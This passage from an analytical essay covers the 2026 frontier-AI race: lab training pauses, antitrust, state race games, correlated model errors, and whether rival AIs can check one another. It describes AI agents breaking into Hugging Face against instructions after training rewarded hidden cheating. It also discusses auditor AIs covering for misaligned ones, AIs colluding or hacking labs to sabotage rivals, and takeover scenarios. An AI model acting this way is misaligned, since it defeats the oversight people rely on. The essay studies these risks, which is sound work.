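Altman agreed with him within hours. Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman backed outside auditors and shared standards but said pacing did not mean an end to innovation.

The companies gave up little by making these statements, and a company that wants rules to keep out smaller competitors might say the same things. But the employees who signed in July included people whose shares would probably be worth more if their company simply won. The companies' later actions are better evidence.

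### The pauses of 2026

On 18 August, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) it was using to prepare its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic, whose own models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests, said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

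In September an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments, repaired the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, disclosed further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The public learned of the restart only the next day. The two organisations had not verified OpenAI's repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

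At the end of September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks in internal tests. Seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic announced the longest delay on 30 November. It had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of training, which uses huge amounts of data. The company also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that period, it will not use the model for research that makes future models more capable (Business Standard, *Is AI development outpacing human control?*).

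Every earlier pause followed an accident or a failed test. Amodei said this one did not, and that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment before continuing. StanislavKrym quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Epoch's index rises by about 14 points a year, so 11 days of progress equals about 0.4 points and six weeks equals about 1.6. The gap between the two leading companies in September was 2 points. If the delay stopped all of Anthropic's progress during those weeks, the company would lose nearly as much ground as a typical lead. The actual loss is probably smaller. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, Amodei admitted in a note that smaller research projects continued and would make up for part of the delay, though far from all of it.

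Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check how much it gave up. A commenter on the LessWrong post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a deception like that would probably produce a whistleblower. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, with more than 100 to follow, and corrected over 18,000 internal security problems. Both steps make it less likely that the company was only putting on a show.

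The pauses are evidence against the model's most pessimistic prediction, that two teams with no gap between them will take no precautions at all. Two companies that were roughly level both stopped some of their most valuable work. But each pause lasted weeks, and Amodei wants a year or two. The events so far are what one would expect if companies will delay work out of caution by up to about the length of a normal lead, and they don't show whether any company would delay longer.

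The timing of Anthropic's delay also fits the model. The company had just regained first place that month, and since February its policy had linked pausing to having a lead. Amodei did not give this as his reason.

### Whether customers and courts are enough

Sacks thinks commercial self-interest can explain the pauses without any agreement between companies. In his September post, which Townhall reproduced, he argued that OpenAI and Anthropic faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products made a truly damaging cyberattack possible, and that customers already avoided models that acted unpredictably. He wrote that after the Hugging Face attack, giving up some raw power for reliability was good business.

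There is some support for this. UA.News reported that Anthropic's shares rose 16 percent on the day it announced the delay, less than two weeks after the company went public. Two other pieces of good news about the shares came out the same day, so the delay may have had nothing to do with the rise. Still, investors did not punish the company. The Semafor editor Reed Albergotti thinks a slower race would help the laboratories financially, because each new model costs so much more than the last.

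Liability works well when the possible damage is less than the company's value. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion, roughly what Anthropic was worth when it went public, has a 1 percent chance of its AI doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the shareholders can lose no more than the company's value, so their expected loss is $15 billion. A $50 billion precaution that removes the danger is well worth it for the public but a bad investment for the shareholders. Liability provides no incentive to prevent a disaster that would leave no courts to enforce it.

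Customers also can't punish what they don't notice, such as a model that serves them perfectly but would help hide a flaw in its successor. Amodei answered Sacks's argument in November. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that liability alone cannot ensure safety, but that regulation should not replace or weaken liability.

Sacks's claim that the leaders could slow down without anyone's permission is better supported. American competition law mainly targets agreements. According to an article on the legal site Lawfare, a company that decides on its own to pause therefore raises little legal concern. The pauses from August to November needed no exemption from that law.

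The best-developed proposal for an agreement to pause, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, would have developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models until somebody had dealt with the danger. The more binding the commitment to pause, the greater the legal risk. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, worries that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies even from joint safety testing and sharing information.

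Sacks told the two companies to stop pretending that they needed competition law suspended "so you can form a cartel". A few lines later he wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". Competition law might prohibit a binding agreement of that sort between the two biggest competitors. His advice works for pauses that are short enough for a company to manage alone.

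In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman say competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. But they also want common standards, so that companies that take longer to secure their models are not at a disadvantage. They say OpenAI's own precautionary pause in September had hurt it competitively.

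### A race to the top

Amodei argues that competition can also make companies safer, which he calls a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes how this works in recruitment. He says many people join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and he asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice.

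The embedded evaluators are a good test of this idea. Anthropic promised in September to admit them, and OpenAI soon made the same promise. Mowshowitz called both commitments excellent but reported in December that neither company was giving evaluators the same access as an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. So the promise spread from one competitor to another, but competition also weakened it.

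Amodei concedes that although a leading company has more influence over other companies' safety standards, its lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is running two races at once, on safety and on capabilities, and draws its rivals into both. The faster pace might be acceptable if the best safety practices are good enough. But if nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe, companies may copy each other's best practices and still build one too early.

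Amodei no longer relies on example alone. Diario TI notes that he presents Anthropic's new measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and that he wants laws because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone. He proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may be used to help build its successors. That is four to six times as long as Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days, and the difference suggests how much less careful competition makes the company.

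### Would one developer be safer?

If rivalry makes developers hurry, an obvious remedy is to have fewer rivals. Armstrong and colleagues think the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to persuade them to merge. In their model, a single team has no rival to fear and can choose complete safety. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival that is close to AGI, and to assist it instead, rests on the same idea.

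A joint project would have other advantages. It could pause for six months without being overtaken by a domestic competitor. Its best safety researchers would all work on the same models, governments would have only one organisation to inspect, and fewer sites would need protection from theft.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and colleagues at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, found it unclear whether a single project would reduce racing or improve security. It would end the race between Western companies, but a huge government-backed project might convince China that it had to speed up. They tentatively opposed a single project because it would put so much power in so few hands.

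Their doubt about racing points to a weakness in mergers as a remedy. A merger removes only the rivals who take part in it. If five American companies became one and a Chinese project were six months behind, the merged project would have a longer lead than any of the five has now, and it could use that lead to work on safety. But governments usually mind losing to a foreign power more than companies mind losing to one another. In the model, the number of competitors, *n*, falls to two while the enmity between them, *e*, rises. At the levels of enmity calculated above, the two changes can roughly cancel out.

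Weaker competition might make developers more careful, even without a merger. In a market with thin profits, a company that spends 10 percent more on testing has to raise its prices and lose customers, or go without profit. A company with some market power can pay for the tests out of its margin. But it can also keep the money, and a monopolist has less reason to care about reliability because its customers can't leave. Whether market power leads to more caution therefore depends a good deal on who runs the company and who supervises it. Shared standards have the advantage that they would remove the penalty for caution while preserving competition.

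### When the competitors are states

Fear of China appears in almost every argument against slowing down, including Amodei's argument against a complete stop. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) first presents the case for a race between states as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In the paper's example, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. A side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Both sides therefore race, and both end up worse off than if they had held back.

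They then question the payoffs. A race would make several catastrophes more likely, including a takeover by misaligned AI, a preventive war and a gradual loss of human influence, and the winner would suffer from most of these too. They also doubt that the first state to build AGI could dominate the others completely. Finally, a state can't treat its opponent's decision as fixed, because racing makes the opponent more likely to race.

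Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions behind the race to superintelligence but argue that they are reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, a rival nuclear power would have good reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. An AI able to defeat every other army would also be a mortal danger to its own makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, whoever ran the AI would hold so much power at home that a democracy would struggle to survive.

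If winning is that dangerous, a state does worse by racing alone than if both sides hold back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back while the other races. Each side does best by doing whatever the other does, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing even if it is certain the other will hold back. With the numbers above, a state that thinks its opponent will hold back with probability *p* expects 3*p* from restraint and *p* + 1 from racing, so it should hold back if *p* is above one half.

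Which of the two games describes reality depends on how dangerous the winner's own AI would be, and the sides disagree about that. A government that expects to control its AI easily will see a prisoner's dilemma. Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join any global agreement. By November 2026, the most the United States and China had achieved was a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

In a trust dilemma, inspections can replace trust. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections because they expect a superintelligence project to resemble a weapons plant, very different from civilian AI and with few ties to the rest of the economy. In 2026, however, Anthropic and OpenAI sell their frontier models to the public and use the same models to build the next ones, so an inspector who counted data centres would learn little about whether a company was racing. The inspector would have to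 watch how the company uses its models in its own research, and Anthropic and OpenAI have so far been reluctant to give even invited evaluators full access to that work.

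## Whether rival AIs can hold one another in check

Suppose five companies each have a superhuman AI, and each AI has a 10 percent chance of being dangerously misaligned. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of the five is misaligned is

*1 − 0.9^5 = 41 percent*

If five companies each build a system with an independent 10 percent chance of being misaligned, the chance that at least one is misaligned is 41 percent, and the chance that all five are is *0.1^5*, or 0.001 percent. If one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe, having five companies instead of one has roughly quadrupled the danger. If good systems can contain a bad one, the danger is closer to 0.001 percent, and competition has removed nearly all of it.

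Good systems might also have to outnumber bad ones to contain them. The chance that three or more of the five are misaligned is 0.9 percent, still far below 10 percent.

The low figures hold only if the AIs become misaligned independently of one another. Suppose one of the ten percentage points comes from a cause that affects every AI at once, such as a flawed training method that all the companies use. The chance that all five are misaligned then rises to 1 percent.

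| Part of each AI's 10 percent risk that has a common cause | At least one misaligned | Three or more | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 1 point | 39% | 1.6% | 1% |
| 5 points | 28% | 5.1% | 5% |
| All 10 points | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A small common cause of failure barely changes the chance that at least one AI system goes wrong, but it makes all of them going wrong together a thousand times more likely. Anyone who relies on good AIs to contain bad ones therefore needs to know how independent the systems are, as well as whether the good ones could stop a bad one.

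### Do different models make different mistakes?

Nobody can yet measure how often powerful AIs will be misaligned, so researchers have studied ordinary wrong answers instead. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Each question has three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On a second set of 12,032 questions, which 349 models had answered, pairs agreed 42 percent of the time, against 13 percent by chance.

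Models from the same company agreed more often, but on Helm the difference was only about two percentage points with other factors held equal. Accuracy had a larger effect there. The more accurate two models were, the more likely they were to give the same wrong answer, even if they came from different companies.

The same researchers simulated a job market in which twenty firms each picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 percent if the rankings had been unrelated. Applying to twenty firms doesn't much help someone whom most of the models underrate.

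Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from the problem that good models agree a lot simply because they are usually right. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82 percent of questions. The researchers therefore built on a measure that removes this agreement:

*similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

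If the two models actually agreed on 91 percent of questions, their similarity would be 0.5. The researchers' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes the models' confidence into account. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

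Similarity between models matters for safety because developers increasingly use AI models to check the work of other models. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One large Qwen model accepted 71 percent of the answers from a smaller Qwen model but only 67 percent of those from a Llama model, even though the Llama model got more questions right on the multiple-choice version of the test (51 percent against 41 percent). The study doesn't establish that similarity causes the higher marks, and it measures similarity using multiple-choice questions.

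### What a second model adds

Several studies from 2026 show how much protection remains when errors overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Among human forecasters the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent forecasters. If *n* forecasters have errors with an average correlation *ρ*, their average forecast is worth that of

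*n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

independent ones. Three models at 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people at 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

Copies of a single model are worth even less. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.68 for copies of the same model and reckons that ten of them are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. By the formula, no number of further copies could raise that above 1.5. (The correlations in the two studies come from different models and questions, so they don't show that copies are more varied than rivals.)

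A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that a majority vote was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best model scored 90.5 percent. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but somebody consulting all 15 would not have known which one to believe.

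Results from programming are more encouraging. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people independently write a program for the same missile-defence task, and found that the programs tended to fail on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million test cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. But when the researchers grouped the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and about two thirds of the groups never failed.

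Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Letting five programs from different models vote raised the share of problems solved from 88 to 91 percent. That was 44 percent of the improvement expected from multiplying the programs' failure probabilities, which assumes that they fail independently. When the programs all came from a single model, the figure was below 30 percent, so in this test using several models helped more than using several copies of one.

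Choosing dissimilar models might help further. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing their answers to open-ended questions. Two texts share a lot of structure if they take up little more space compressed together than one does alone. The researchers then measured how often pairs of models failed together on ten unrelated benchmarks, adjusting for wrong answers that almost every model tends to give. The most dissimilar pairs still failed together more often than chance would predict, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs. The researchers have not tested whether a team of dissimilar models performs better.

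The number of companies is a poor measure of how much their AI models differ, because companies train on much the same text. They also adapt the same base models and test their products on the same benchmarks, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out.

Even models with different weaknesses may receive the same false information. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated markets in which copies of one model traded alongside random traders. With ordinary news, the AI traders kept prices closer to the true value. But when AIs did all the trading and all of them kept reading commentary that understated the true value by 25 to 30 percent, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline. A misaligned AI might likewise mislead several of its watchers with one lie that they all read.

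### From shared mistakes to shared aims

These experiments are only indirect evidence about misalignment, because a model can get Colombian law wrong without having harmful goals. But they make it hard to assume that separately built models are independent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that separately developed systems may share vulnerabilities because they seem to process information in similar ways. If misalignment also comes from widely used training methods, much of each AI's 10 percent risk has a common cause.

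AIs that are misaligned in the same way will not necessarily cooperate. Suppose five AIs each care only about getting the highest score on their own task. They might all break into a computer to get the answers, but they would have no particular reason to help one another, and one might report another's cheating if that improved its own score. Whether misaligned AIs would cooperate matters mainly if the good systems cannot overpower the bad ones.

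### Attack and defence

To contain a misaligned AI, other AIs have to notice what it is doing and be able to stop it. Millidge thinks a lot depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage. If attack is much easier, a single misaligned AI could do immense damage or even take over. If the two are about equal, a large enough majority of aligned AIs could contain it and shut it down, much as a mostly law-abiding society copes with its criminals.

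In computer security, defenders can search their own software first. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and any good AI finds 90 of them, which the defender then repairs. The attacker's AI will find about nine of the remaining ten if its mistakes are independent of those made by the defender's AI, but none if its mistakes are exactly the same. Shared blind spots, which are a serious problem when one AI supervises another, would therefore protect the defender here.

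A defender who used two independent models would leave one flaw instead of ten. Competition therefore helps defenders who can use every leading model but hurts those who can afford only one. A small hospital might fix every flaw that one company's AI could find and still be vulnerable to an attacker who uses another company's.

The events of 2026 include evidence for both sides. Companies have used Mythos Preview for security work and, according to Meta, open models to repair their systems after attacks. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any human attacker directing them. Unlike successful attacks, those that fail because an AI has already found and repaired the flaw don't make the news, so it is unclear from these events whether attackers or defenders are gaining overall.

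Millidge thinks the quickest way for an AI to dominate its rivals would be to hack the laboratories building them. It could delete them, or introduce small errors that made them worse without anyone noticing. He believes defence generally has the advantage in computer security, especially with AI engineers to help, but he suspects that an AI that had completed recursive self-improvement would be a very powerful attacker. Rivals may therefore fail to contain an AI that is far ahead of them, even if they can contain an equal.

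Biological attacks are harder to defend against because defenders cannot patch people in advance as they can software. Suppose an outbreak doubles every four days and AI has cut the time needed to produce a vaccine to 100 days. By then, one case could have become about 33 million if nothing else slowed the spread. A thousand good AIs would help only if they stopped the attacker from making the virus, or if people could quickly start using masks, tests and air filters.

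Attackers face disadvantages too. Millidge points out that they probably have to work in secret while defenders can work openly, and that a defence or cure may be easier to develop than the weapon is to build and spread. He estimates that a capable AI might need weeks to months to prepare a biological attack, giving others some time to notice. None of the 2026 break-ins involved biology, so they are weak evidence of which side would win there. Until there is better evidence, the 41 percent figure seems more relevant to a pandemic, and the figures for several simultaneous failures are more relevant to software.

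Millidge also argues that many precautions against a misaligned AI harming people would keep an aligned AI from disabling a misaligned rival. If developers train their AIs never to attack anyone's computers, the aligned ones can repair their own systems and raise the alarm, but people have to disable the rival. Allowing some AIs to attack makes those AIs more dangerous if they turn out to be misaligned.

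### A balance that leaves people out

Even a stable balance of power among AIs might not protect people. Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of Quora who has served on OpenAI's board, asked on Twitter for the strongest arguments against a future in which many people have strong AI and a balance between the systems keeps order. Yudkowsky answered that superintelligences would be able to reach agreements that humans could not take part in, and that they would form a natural coalition that balanced power among its members but excluded people.

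One kind of agreement he had in mind was a "logical handshake". In a prisoner's dilemma like the race between states, two parties who cannot trust each other end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose that both are computer programs that can read each other's code, and that each contains the rule "cooperate only if the other program has this same rule". Neither can exploit the other, so both can safely cooperate. People can't make such an agreement because they have no code for the other party to read.

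D'Angelo replied that lawyers are in a similar position. Prosecutors and defence lawyers speak the same jargon and deal with each other far more often than with any one client, yet the legal system mostly works. Yudkowsky answered that all the lawyers together could not easily exterminate everyone else. D'Angelo thought they wouldn't do it even if they could, because it would make them worse off and go against their values, and he expected much the same of AIs.

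Yudkowsky agreed that many lawyers wouldn't want to. But he said that building even one AI with values like that is the alignment problem. Without such an AI, he argued, the coalition would have no practical reason to protect people and some reasons to get rid of them. People might, for example, build a rival superintelligence or be in the way of industry on a scale that would boil the oceans. D'Angelo answered that stopping people from building AIs would be much easier than exterminating them. He said he might kill an ant in his house but wouldn't waste time killing all the ants outside.

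The two men disagree mainly about how likely each AI is to be misaligned. If the chance is 10 percent and the AIs are independent, a coalition of five will almost certainly include several that care about people and can bargain for them. If the chance is 90 percent, there is a 59 percent chance that all five will be misaligned, even if they are independent. Competition is then a weak safeguard, whether attack or defence has the advantage.

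The argument also assumes that AIs can verify one another's intentions. Today's models have enormous numbers of parameters that even their makers can't fully interpret, so an AI could not tell from a rival's parameters whether the rival would keep its word. An AI could also show its partner one model and run another. Logical handshakes therefore probably require much better tools, or much more capable AIs, than exist now.

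Cooperation does not always need proof, however. Companies keep agreements because they want to do business again, and AIs could do the same. Similar models might also find it easier to predict one another, since a copy can work out what another copy will do by asking what it would do itself. Rival models are similar enough to share mistakes, so they could have some of this ability too.

### Allying against the strongest

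Millidge expects AIs to ally against each other first. In strategy games such as Civilization, bigger empires grow faster, so one player should eventually overwhelm the rest. This seldom happens among human players, because the others see it coming and ally against the leader. He thinks a group of AIs that emerged at about the same time would do the same. An AI with a small lead might defeat any one rival but not several at once.

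Suppose the leading AI has 30 percent of the power and seven others have 10 percent each. The leader can beat any two of the others but loses to any four. A coalition can stop it only by forming soon enough. If the leader's power doubled every month while the others stood still, it would be stronger than all seven combined in about five weeks. Millidge makes the same exception for extremely fast growth, so his argument gives someone who expects a very fast takeoff no reason to worry less.

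Millidge notes that such alliances form more readily in games than they did in history, because players can talk instantly and care about little except winning. AIs could also talk instantly, but if they wanted something other than power over one another, they might prefer to make a deal. He suggests they could end the stalemate by sharing the universe in proportion to the power each has on Earth.

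A deal among AIs to divide everything according to power resembles what Yudkowsky fears. People would get a share only if they still had power or if some of the AIs acted on their behalf. Millidge gives a good reason to doubt that one AI would dominate the others, but Yudkowsky never claimed that one would have to.

There is no obvious reason why AIs must all side with one another against people. If there were five AIs, three could combine against the other two, and those two might then want human allies who controlled power stations, chip factories or armies. Human support would count for much less if AIs ran all of these themselves. This is one reason why the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe could matter even if no AI seeks power.

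### Paying an AI to find fault

People can assign some AIs to watch others, rather than wait to see which alliances AIs form. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who is married to Anthropic's president, discusses such "checks and balances" in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*. He compares humanity to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can't tell an honest applicant from a clever fraud, but might get the applicants to expose one another.

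Karnofsky's simplest example is computer security. A misaligned AI that finds a flaw might keep quiet about it in case it is useful later. Developers could train several AIs rewarded only for finding and repairing flaws that the others missed. An AI that kept a flaw to itself would score badly, and it couldn't be sure the others would keep quiet too. Other AIs could audit plans or help people interpret what is going on inside a model.

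Suppose each of five AI auditors has a 20 percent chance of covering up for a misaligned AI. The chance that all five do so is about 0.03 percent if they decide independently, but 20 percent if they are copies that always decide alike. Karnofsky recommends using AIs different enough to make coordination difficult, including some that developers have deliberately made less capable. A powerful AI would then have to deceive a variety of systems as well as people.

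The experiments on shared mistakes suggest a trade-off between such variety and capability. The most capable models tend to make the most similar errors, so an auditor capable enough to check another AI may also share its blind spots. A weaker auditor may be more independent but miss more. Using both kinds is the obvious answer, but nobody knows how much weaker an auditor can be and still be useful.

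Somebody also has to judge the accusations. If five honest auditors each independently raise a false alarm in 5 percent of checks, at least one of them will raise a false alarm in about 23 percent of checks. People can identify the false alarms when the evidence is easy to test, such as a security flaw that an engineer can reproduce. This is much harder when two AIs disagree about the purpose of a complicated plan. Karnofsky worries that the eight-year-old would be unable to referee, and that advanced AIs might one day coordinate so well that using one to supervise another would be hopeless.

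AIs can check one another without rival companies, since a single developer could train a varied group of auditors. Competition makes it easier to obtain different models, and a company has little reason to hide a competitor's faults. But an outside AI can find those faults only if it has access to the competitor's systems, which companies have been reluctant to give even to human evaluators. Karnofsky thinks approaches like this are much more promising if developers move cautiously than if they race.

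### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They were supposed to work in isolation but had found a way to communicate. Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also entered outside systems during tests.

The attack on Hugging Face showed that copies of one model can act together against their developer's instructions. The 1,200 agents had the same training and were working on the same kind of task, so they needed little coordination to pursue the same goal. For the same reason, they could not be relied on as 1,200 separate safeguards.

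About 500 agents did not join the attack. An AI that declines to take part in an attack is not much of a check on other AIs unless it also reports the attack, and whatever these agents did, it didn't alert OpenAI in time. The company did not establish that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public.

Similar failures at four companies suggest a common cause. If each company had an independent 10 percent chance of such an incident, the chance of all four having one would be 1 in 10,000. Either the chance was much higher than 10 percent at each company, or something they shared made the incidents likely. But entering an outside system during a test falls far short of trying to disempower humanity, so these incidents can't be the basis for the 10 percent figure in the calculation about dangerous misalignment.

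Breakthrough Journal proposes an explanation for the Hugging Face case that other developers should recognise. Training had rewarded undetected cheating, so the agents learned to cheat and to hide it. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power in a poorly secured environment, with its commercial safeguards switched off. The article adds that every prominent incident involved models in training, under conditions meant to test their limits, and that released models with reasonable safeguards have not clearly shown dangerous misalignment.

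This is a fair reason not to treat the attack as the start of a rebellion. It is less reassuring about whether rival AIs are independent of one another, because every leading developer trains models by rewarding results, and any of them can accidentally reward cheating it fails to notice. Better security would make a similar attack less likely to succeed, but it would not remove the models' tendency to cheat.

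The incidents are not evidence that rival developers' models would ally, because the agents in July were copies from one company with a shared task and a way to communicate. Claude, Gemini and GPT models would normally have different tasks and owners, and might gain more by exposing each other than by cooperating. Researchers could test this by having models from different companies check one another's work, giving them an incentive to hide problems, and counting how often they report the problems they find.
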